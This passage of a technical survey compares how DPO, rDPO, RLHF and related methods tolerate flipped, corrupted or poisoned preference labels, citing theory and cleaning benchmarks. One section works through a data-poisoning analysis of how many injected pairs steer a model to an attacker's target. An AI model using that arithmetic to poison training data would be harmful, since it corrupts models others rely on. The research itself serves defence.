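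Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2 large and 1,697 pairs of financial advice written by GPT-4o to test whether it matters if labels are corrupted before or after some are flipped for privacy. rDPO did better when the corruption came first, and the gap widened as the privacy protection became stronger. Part of the gap arises because their corruption step makes every label it selects wrong, so when it comes last, no privacy flip can accidentally correct those labels. If 10% of labels are corrupted and 27% are flipped for privacy, about 32% end up wrong when corruption comes first and 34% when it comes last. They trained models only with DPO and rDPO, so the experiment doesn't compare DPO with RLHF.

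### Pessimism without a reward model

The coverage advantage in that theorem turns out not to need a reward model. A variant of DPO called χPO obtains it by changing the penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO measures how far an answer has moved by $\log\rho(y)$, the log of its probability relative to the reference model. χPO uses

$$\phi(\rho) = \rho + \log\rho$$

instead, which makes its margin $v = \beta\,[\phi(\rho(y_w)) - \phi(\rho(y_l))]$. To reach a margin of 2 with $\beta = 0.1$ by raising the chosen answer alone, DPO would have to make it $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as probable as before. χPO needs a factor of about 18. The trained model can therefore express a strong preference while staying close to the answers that the data cover.

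Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, then replaced the logarithmic loss with a squared error in the predicted probability:

$$L(v) = \big(1-\sigma(v)\big)^2.$$

This loss never exceeds 1, while at a margin of −10 the DPO loss is about 10. The pull on the margin is $2\,\sigma(v)\,\sigma(-v)^2$, which is 0.18 at a margin of −2 and 0.01 at −5, so a strongly contradicted label has little influence. That protects against wrong labels and, as with Dr. DPO, makes it hard to learn correct exceptions. But the squared loss has an advantage over the sigmoid loss, which turns every preference into a certainty. Its average over recorded labels is lowest at $\sigma(v) = q$, the recorded probability, so the model keeps the strength of each preference. (For random flips at a known rate, Square χPO also rescales the labels to recover the true probability.)

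The guarantee covers Huber corruption, in which each label comes from the true preferences with probability $1-\alpha$ and from an arbitrary source with probability $\alpha$. The source can behave differently on every pair. For example, $\alpha = 0.3$ if 30% of the labels come from a judge who always picks the longer answer. The adversary in the unified analysis is stronger, because it sees all the labels before choosing which to change.

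Zhou and colleagues prove that the lost reward is at most of order

$$e^{2R}\,\frac{V}{R}\,\sqrt{C}\,\left(\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \sqrt\alpha\right).$$

$R$ is the range of the true reward, $V$ limits the size of the margins, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models training could choose from, and $C$ measures how well the data cover a single good model's answers. If the corruption comes after the private flips, $\sqrt\alpha$ becomes $\sqrt{\alpha/(1-2\varepsilon)}$. With 40% private flips, this multiplies the corruption term by 2.2, compared with 5 in the unified analysis, which assumes the stronger adversary.

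Unlike the unified analysis, this result doesn't require rewards or models to be linear in fixed features, but it does require the best model under χPO's penalty to be among those that training could reach. The bound is too loose to guide a developer. With a reward range of 3 and 1% corruption, the bound's corruption term alone is at least $e^6 \times 0.1 \approx 40$ times an unspecified constant, though the loss can't exceed 3. The theorem does establish that a method without a reward model can have the kind of coverage guarantee that pessimistic RLHF has.

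Training again uses a separate model when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can describe their choices. For such preferences, Zhou and colleagues first fit a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer, then use its predictions to train the language model on prompts without labels.

### How many poisoned pairs each method withstands

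An attacker might add new pairs instead of changing labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many added pairs would make training produce a model of the attacker's choice. The paper assumes linear rewards, log-linear models, and an attacker who knows the whole training setup and can write a pair with any desired difference in features.

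The calculation is simplest when the attacker supplies all the data. Suppose the reward model's loss includes a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2$ on its weights $\omega$, and the attacker wants the weights to be $\omega^\dagger$. The attacker adds $n$ copies of one pair whose feature difference $x$ points in the direction of $\omega^\dagger$. Training settles where the pull of the pairs equals the pull of the penalty:

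$$n\,\sigma(-z)\,x = \lambda\,\omega^\dagger, \qquad z = \omega^\dagger \cdot x.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\omega^\dagger$ gives $n\,z/(1+e^z) = \lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2$. The fraction $z/(1+e^z)$ is never larger than about 0.278, because the logistic loss pulls less on a pair that the model already fits well. The attacker therefore needs about

$$n_{\text{RLHF}} \approx \frac{\lambda\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2}{0.278}$$

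pairs. In DPO, the penalty applies to the distance from the reference model's weights, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, so reaching a target $\theta^\dagger$ takes about $\lambda\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2/0.278$ pairs, or slightly fewer if the attacker will accept a near miss.

Nika and colleagues also consider the general case, in which the attacker adds preference pairs to an existing dataset. They prove that the attacker needs at least some multiple of the number of pairs to attack DPO as to attack RLHF. This multiple grows with the distance between the target and the reference model, so they conclude that DPO is less susceptible relative to RLHF the further the attacker wants to move the model.

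The comparison depends heavily on the penalty. If both methods use the same features, reward weights of $\omega^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ produce the target model. Substituting these weights into the RLHF formula shows that DPO requires $1/\beta^2$ times as many pairs as RLHF, or 100 times as many at $\beta = 0.1$. This difference arises only because the same $\lambda$ applies to weights on different scales, and a penalty 100 times as strong on the reward model would remove it.

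The lower bound for DPO can also be uninformative. It subtracts the number of existing pairs, as if every clean pair already helped the attacker. With 10,000 existing pairs and $\lambda = 1$, it is informative only if the target's weights are at least 53 units from the reference model's. Nika and colleagues consider large distances realistic, since an attacker usually wants a very different model. They leave attacks that only flip existing labels to future work, so their result doesn't show which method withstands flipped labels better.

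### Larger models and online DPO

Evidence from larger models is indirect. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and with PPO, using three random seeds for each. It trained the model both towards and away from a quality such as helpfulness and compared the changes in the weights. A cosine similarity of 1 between two seeds means that the weights changed in the same direction.

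| Training | Towards helpfulness | Away from helpfulness | Combined direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| PPO | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.257 |

The paper suggests that PPO varied more because it is sensitive to noise in the reward. That would weaken the smoothing argument, but nobody flipped any labels in this experiment, and PPO also varies between runs because it trains on randomly generated answers. DPO could also be consistent without being accurate, since it could make the same error with every seed.

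Online versions of DPO fall between the two methods. The language model writes new answers during training, a reward model or an AI judge picks the better one, and DPO trains on the result. Fu and Xue ran a slow version of this, with three rounds of DPO, in which the harm from flipped labels roughly doubled. However, they flipped the reward model's choices at random and had no PPO run for comparison.

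A reward model trained on noisy human labels could make training less vulnerable to careless labellers but more vulnerable to biased ones. With enough data and 20% random flips, the reward model still ranks the answers correctly, so the labels it gives to new pairs contain no flips. But in the earlier example of a judge who mislabels 200 of 300 medical pairs, the reward model learns to score the worse medical answer higher and would mislabel all 300.

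### An experiment that could settle the question

Comparing only DPO with PPO can't show which part of RLHF matters, because PPO adds a reward model, fresh answers and a different training algorithm all at once. Four training procedures would separate these:

| Procedure | Source of the labels | Answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | people | original pairs |
| DPO on relabelled pairs | reward model | original pairs |
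| Online DPO | reward model | fresh answers |
| PPO | reward model scores | fresh answers |

The first two rows differ only in whether the language model learns from people's labels directly or through a reward model. Moving to online DPO adds fresh answers, and moving to PPO changes the algorithm. All four methods should start from the same model, preferably one much larger than GPT-2, and use the same human comparisons. Researchers would then flip the same labels for all four, at random in one set of runs and in favour of longer answers in another. They should also compare the finished models at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because otherwise a method could look robust only because it changed the model less.

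The quantity of interest is how much more one method loses than another:

$$D = (\text{PPO}_{\text{clean}} - \text{PPO}_{\text{noisy}}) - (\text{DPO}_{\text{clean}} - \text{DPO}_{\text{noisy}}).$$

In the film-review experiment, $D$ was $0.21 - 0.11 = 0.10$. Measuring $D$ for a large model would take many test prompts, because it combines the errors of four results. If the win rates are near 50% and come from separate samples, a margin of error of three percentage points on $D$ requires about 4,300 prompts per result. Each method would also need several training runs, because PPO results can vary a lot between seeds. The judges should be people who check the facts, or at least a model that wasn't used in the labelling, since a policy that exploits its reward model's errors could also score well with a similar judge.

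## How the remedies compare on unaltered datasets

Most tests of these remedies use datasets in which the remedy's inventors flipped some labels at random. Random flips suit most of the methods, but an ordinary dataset may have few randomly flipped labels and many other faults, such as prompts that nobody could answer well. Developers need comparisons on unaltered datasets to find out whether a remedy is worth using, preferably run by people who didn't invent it.

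### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li's PrefCleanBench compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Eight look for wrong labels using GPT-4o, the reward gap or a committee of six public reward models, and either remove or relabel the pairs they flag. The other five use general measures of data quality. Two of these keep only the 6,000 prompts with the most complex or most varied subject tags, and three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answer.

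For each version of the data, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the chosen answers and then trained it with DPO for one epoch, so cleaning affected both stages. A reward model from outside the committee scored the results:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
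| Committee majority, relabel | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee, relabel | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, relabel | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, relabel | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Prompt usefulness gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
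| Prompt usefulness gap, relabel | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |
| Prompt usefulness, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Most varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the pairs whose labels most of the committee rejected was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Overall, cleaning raised the score in 22 of 52 cases, but in only 3 of 13 on UltraFeedback.

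GPT-4o's judgments look more favourable. On 200 test prompts per dataset, it compared each model trained on cleaned data with the model trained on the original data. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied more than half the time in 45 of the 52 cases. But two equally good models that tie in a share $t$ of comparisons each have a win-tie rate of $(1+t)/2$, which is 65% when 30% are ties, so a rate of 60% needn't mean any improvement. On PKU-SafeRLHF, relabelling by committee majority halved the reward but still produced a win-tie rate of 55%.

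The rewards also vary for no obvious reason. When Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF by reward gap, the rewards were 6.00, 6.48, 5.88 and 5.87. Differences of about half a point may therefore be chance. By that standard, of the committee's gains on the four datasets, only those on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are convincing. Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20–30% of the data works best, but removing 10% gave the highest reward in four of the eight combinations of method and dataset they tried.

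### Removal, relabelling and poor prompts

When the same detector flagged the pairs, removing them gave a higher reward than relabelling them in 16 of 20 cases. This is partly because many flagged pairs have a poor prompt and no good answer, which relabelling can't fix. By contrast, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had kept, and these tended to have a clear question or instruction. Some flagged pairs also had correct labels, which relabelling made wrong.

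The two methods that select prompts by their tags fit this explanation. They don't use the preference label and they discard more than 96% of HH-RLHF, yet both raised the reward on that dataset by at least 0.7. An improvement after cleaning is therefore poor evidence that the method found wrong labels. The improvement could come from shorter training, since at a batch size of 64 the 6,000 remaining pairs provide about 94 updates and the full dataset about 2,500. Removing pairs at random would have tested this, but none of the 13 methods does so.

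The collapse on PKU-SafeRLHF is weaker evidence against relabelling than it seems. Relabelling the pairs that the majority rejected cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.18, but removing only the pairs that all six models rejected cut it to 3.27. Removing a larger set that included those pairs raised the reward to 8.48, and it is hard to see why removing only some of the set would do so much harm. Two other reward models also gave the collapsed models low scores, so the judge is probably not the cause. Perhaps training on this dataset can end in two very different states, such as refusing harmful requests or complying with them, and small changes to the data determine which. Repeated runs would test this explanation.

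With a better detector, relabelling can work, as it did for Liu and colleagues in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Adding relabelled pairs to their 26 million cleaned ones raised the reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The PrefCleanBench committee may fall well short of the roughly 88% accuracy that relabelling needed to beat removal in the earlier example. Yeh and Li chose its members for their RewardBench scores of 90–95%. Liu and colleagues tested four of the six on a benchmark of real human preferences, where they picked the preferred answer only 61–64% of the time. (Disagreement among people accounts for part of the shortfall, and a majority vote may be more accurate than its members.)

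### How independent the judges were

Liu and colleagues also report that the same four models were right on 42–56% of pairs where style favors the worse answer, which is about as good as guessing. A committee with this weakness will reject some correct labels because the better answer is plainly written, and a judge with the same weakness will score the removal of those labels as an improvement.

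The main judge, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, had no vote on the committee, but it isn't fully independent. According to its model card on Hugging Face, it combines scores for five attributes from HelpSteer2, one of the four datasets in the benchmark. Its developers used Skywork's preference data to train the layer that combines the scores, and the committee includes a Skywork reward model.

Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. Removing data by committee majority beat no cleaning in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, on UltraFeedback, the model trained on uncleaned data scored highest. One of the two reward models comes from the same series as a committee member.

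Bias shared by the detector and the judge doesn't explain all the results. GPT-4o served as both, but models trained on data filtered by GPT-4o had win-tie rates of only 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. The choice of judge can still determine which method appears to win, as it did when Kim and colleagues compared DPO-PRO with DPO on data without injected flips.

### Other models and training algorithms

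Yeh and Li repeated the test of their best method with four more base models. The table gives the change in reward after removing the pairs that the committee majority rejected:

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.09 | +0.11 | +2.65 | −0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | −0.05 | +1.43 | 0.00 |
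| phi-2 | +0.66 | −0.07 | +1.63 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.42 | +0.05 | +2.71 | −0.12 |

Cleaning improves results for every model on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but the average change on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 is close to zero. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many harmful requests, for which both answers may be bad, and HelpSteer2's labels already draw on several annotators per answer. Whether to clean a dataset therefore seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model.

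With Llama-3-8B, they also tried seven other training algorithms: IPO, SLiC, rDPO, CPO, KTO, AOT and ORPO. Counting DPO, removal by committee majority raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The exceptions were KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the reward fell from 3.83 to 3.37, and CPO on HelpSteer2, where it fell from 6.92 to 4.31. ORPO's gain of 2.47 points on UltraFeedback is suspiciously large, since no other algorithm gained more than 0.34 there.

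Selecting the most complex prompts was less reliable across models. With phi-2 on HH-RLHF, it lowered the reward from 5.63 to 4.38 and had a win-tie rate of 39.5%.

Cleaning by committee is practical for a small laboratory, though it takes longer than training. Scoring the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF with all six models took less than six hours on four Nvidia H200 processors, compared with at most three and a half hours for both stages of training. Scoring the same pairs with GPT-4o would have cost about $350.

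### rDPO without injected flips

In PrefCleanBench's results on uncleaned data, rDPO scored lower than DPO on all four datasets. The rewards were 4.24 for rDPO and 6.00 for DPO on HH-RLHF, 3.66 and 4.11 on UltraFeedback, 4.90 and 6.32 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 5.81 and 6.51 on HelpSteer2. On HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, rDPO came last of the eight algorithms.

This result may be weak evidence of how well rDPO handles noisy labels, which it was designed for. Yeh and Li's list of training settings doesn't include a flip rate for rDPO. The default in Hugging Face's TRL library is 0, which makes rDPO identical to DPO. If they used that value, the whole gap is due to chance or a difference in implementation. If they used a high value, rDPO would have exaggerated the preferences. The list also gives only one $\beta$, 0.1, and one learning rate. rDPO pushes the model harder on every pair than DPO does, so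 the same settings can move it further from the reference model. The comparison also relies on reward models, because Yeh and Li used GPT-4o only to compare models trained with the same algorithm.

After cleaning (removal by committee majority), rDPO's deficit grew from 1.76 to 1.90 points on HH-RLHF and from 1.42 to 2.44 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It hardly changed on the other two datasets. If wrong labels had caused the deficit, cleaning should have narrowed it, although a fixed flip rate overcorrects more on cleaner data, which could hide some narrowing. Cleaning raised rDPO's reward on all four datasets, so correcting the loss did not make cleaning unnecessary.

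Other studies also trained both methods on data without injected flips, and their results conflict:

| Study | Model and data | Measure | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Llama-2-7B; HH-RLHF | gain in win rate | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B; HH-RLHF | win rate | 54.4 | 52.2 |
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral-7B; UltraFeedback prompts | length-adjusted win rate | 28.5 | 28.1 |
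| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B; UltraFeedback prompts | length-adjusted win rate | 40.8 | 37.3 |
| *CompassDPO* | Llama-3-8B; PKU-SafeRLHF | win rate | 69.2 | 82.1 |

The last row conflicts most with PrefCleanBench's result, because rDPO is 13 points ahead there even though the dataset is the same and the model is also a Llama-3-8B. The studies use different judges and settings, either of which could reverse the order. On present evidence, rDPO's effect on ordinary data depends on how the developer sets it up, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of correcting real label errors.

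### Noise-robust losses in other hands

Nishimori and colleagues provide a partial replication that favours noise-robust losses. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, and GPT-4o mini compared its answers with reference answers for 1,024 test prompts. The sigmoid loss is their own proposal, but they also tested rDPO and the loss from ROPO, without ROPO's filtering and new pairs. The win rates were:

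| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

rDPO received the true rate of injected flips, which is zero for the original labels, so in those columns it is identical to DPO. More surprisingly, rDPO also didn't help when 40% of the labels were flipped, even though it had the right rate.

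The ROPO loss beat DPO on the original labels of both datasets. In Liang and colleagues' own test on UltraFeedback, which used a different model, it did slightly worse than DPO before any labels were flipped. Flipping 40% of the labels hardly changed its lead here, which went from 1.8 to 1.6 points on HH-RLHF and from 2.6 to 2.9 on UltraFeedback. If the loss helped mainly by resisting random errors, the lead should have grown. That explanation fits the sigmoid loss better, since its lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback.

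Some of the advantage on original labels could come from errors already in the data, and some from the choice of $\beta$, which was 0.1 for every loss. Nishimori and colleagues generated answers with ten random seeds and tested the differences for significance, but those tests don't account for variation between training runs.

Their smaller experiment with handwritten digits shows how much injected flips can exaggerate a remedy's value. The task was to learn that the larger of two digits is better. The labels came from the Bradley–Terry model with the digits as rewards, so some were wrong even before any were flipped, mostly for neighbouring digits. A reward model trained with the logistic loss, which DPO uses, identified the larger digit in 89.8% of test pairs, compared with 91.2% for one trained with the sigmoid loss. After 40% of labels were flipped at random, the figures were 58.3% and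 68.8%. The sigmoid loss's lead was therefore 1.4 points when errors fell mostly on close pairs and 10.5 points after random flips were added. A developer whose data contain mainly errors on close pairs should expect the smaller benefit.

### Filtering tested on questions with known answers

Testing a trained model on questions with known answers avoids relying on a biased judge. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this approach to compare five public DPO datasets, with 14 benchmarks that include mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A reward model's preferences matched only 70–80% of the labels in four of the datasets. They matched more of the labels in the fifth, which consists of programming tasks, perhaps because faults in code are easier to see.

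They then built a new dataset from all five. For the first version, they kept pairs that had a good prompt and a chosen answer with the higher reward, then dropped those whose chosen answer scored low. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Across eight models, the average benchmark score was only about 0.2 points higher than with TuluDPO, and two models did worse.

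The filter had removed too many useful examples. Djuhera and colleagues put back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, then 3,000 reasoning or information-seeking pairs, some with mediocre prompts. The final version, UltraMix, beat TuluDPO on all eight models by an average of 1.6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from restoring pairs chosen for their subject. Since UltraMix also draws on more sources than TuluDPO, the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of removing wrong labels, but it shows that a filter based on prompt quality and reward can discard useful examples.

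### What a dataset with verified labels would add

All these studies evaluate a remedy by the model it produces. They can't measure a detector's recall (the share of wrong labels it catches) or false-positive rate (the share of correct labels it flags), because nobody knows which labels in the original datasets are wrong.

A developer could estimate a dataset's flip rate and a detector's accuracy without having people verify every pair. Suppose a detector flags 25% of the pairs, and people check random samples of the flagged and unflagged pairs. If 40% of the flagged labels and 5% of the others are wrong, the overall flip rate is $0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.05 = 13.75\%$. The detector's recall is $0.10/0.1375 = 73\%$, and its false-positive rate is $0.15/0.8625 = 17\%$. Removing the flagged pairs would lower the flip rate to 5%, while reversing their labels would raise it to 18.75%.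 The developer could learn this before training any models.

The samples would have to be fairly large. With 500 pairs in each, the 5% estimate for unflagged pairs has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so recall could be from about 66% to 82%. The people checking would need time, search tools and options beyond "right" and "wrong" to record that the answers are equally good, that both are bad, that the prompt is faulty or that the choice is a matter of taste. Without those options, a method that removes unusable prompts would appear to be removing good data.

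Verified labels would also let researchers test directly whether injected noise affects the remedies in the same way as the original errors. They could make two versions of a fully verified set of pairs. The first would keep the original wrong labels, and the second would correct them and then flip the same number of labels at random. Both versions would have the same prompts, answers and error rate, so any difference in how much a remedy helps would come from which pairs have wrong labels. Training on the fully corrected labels would show how much improvement was possible.
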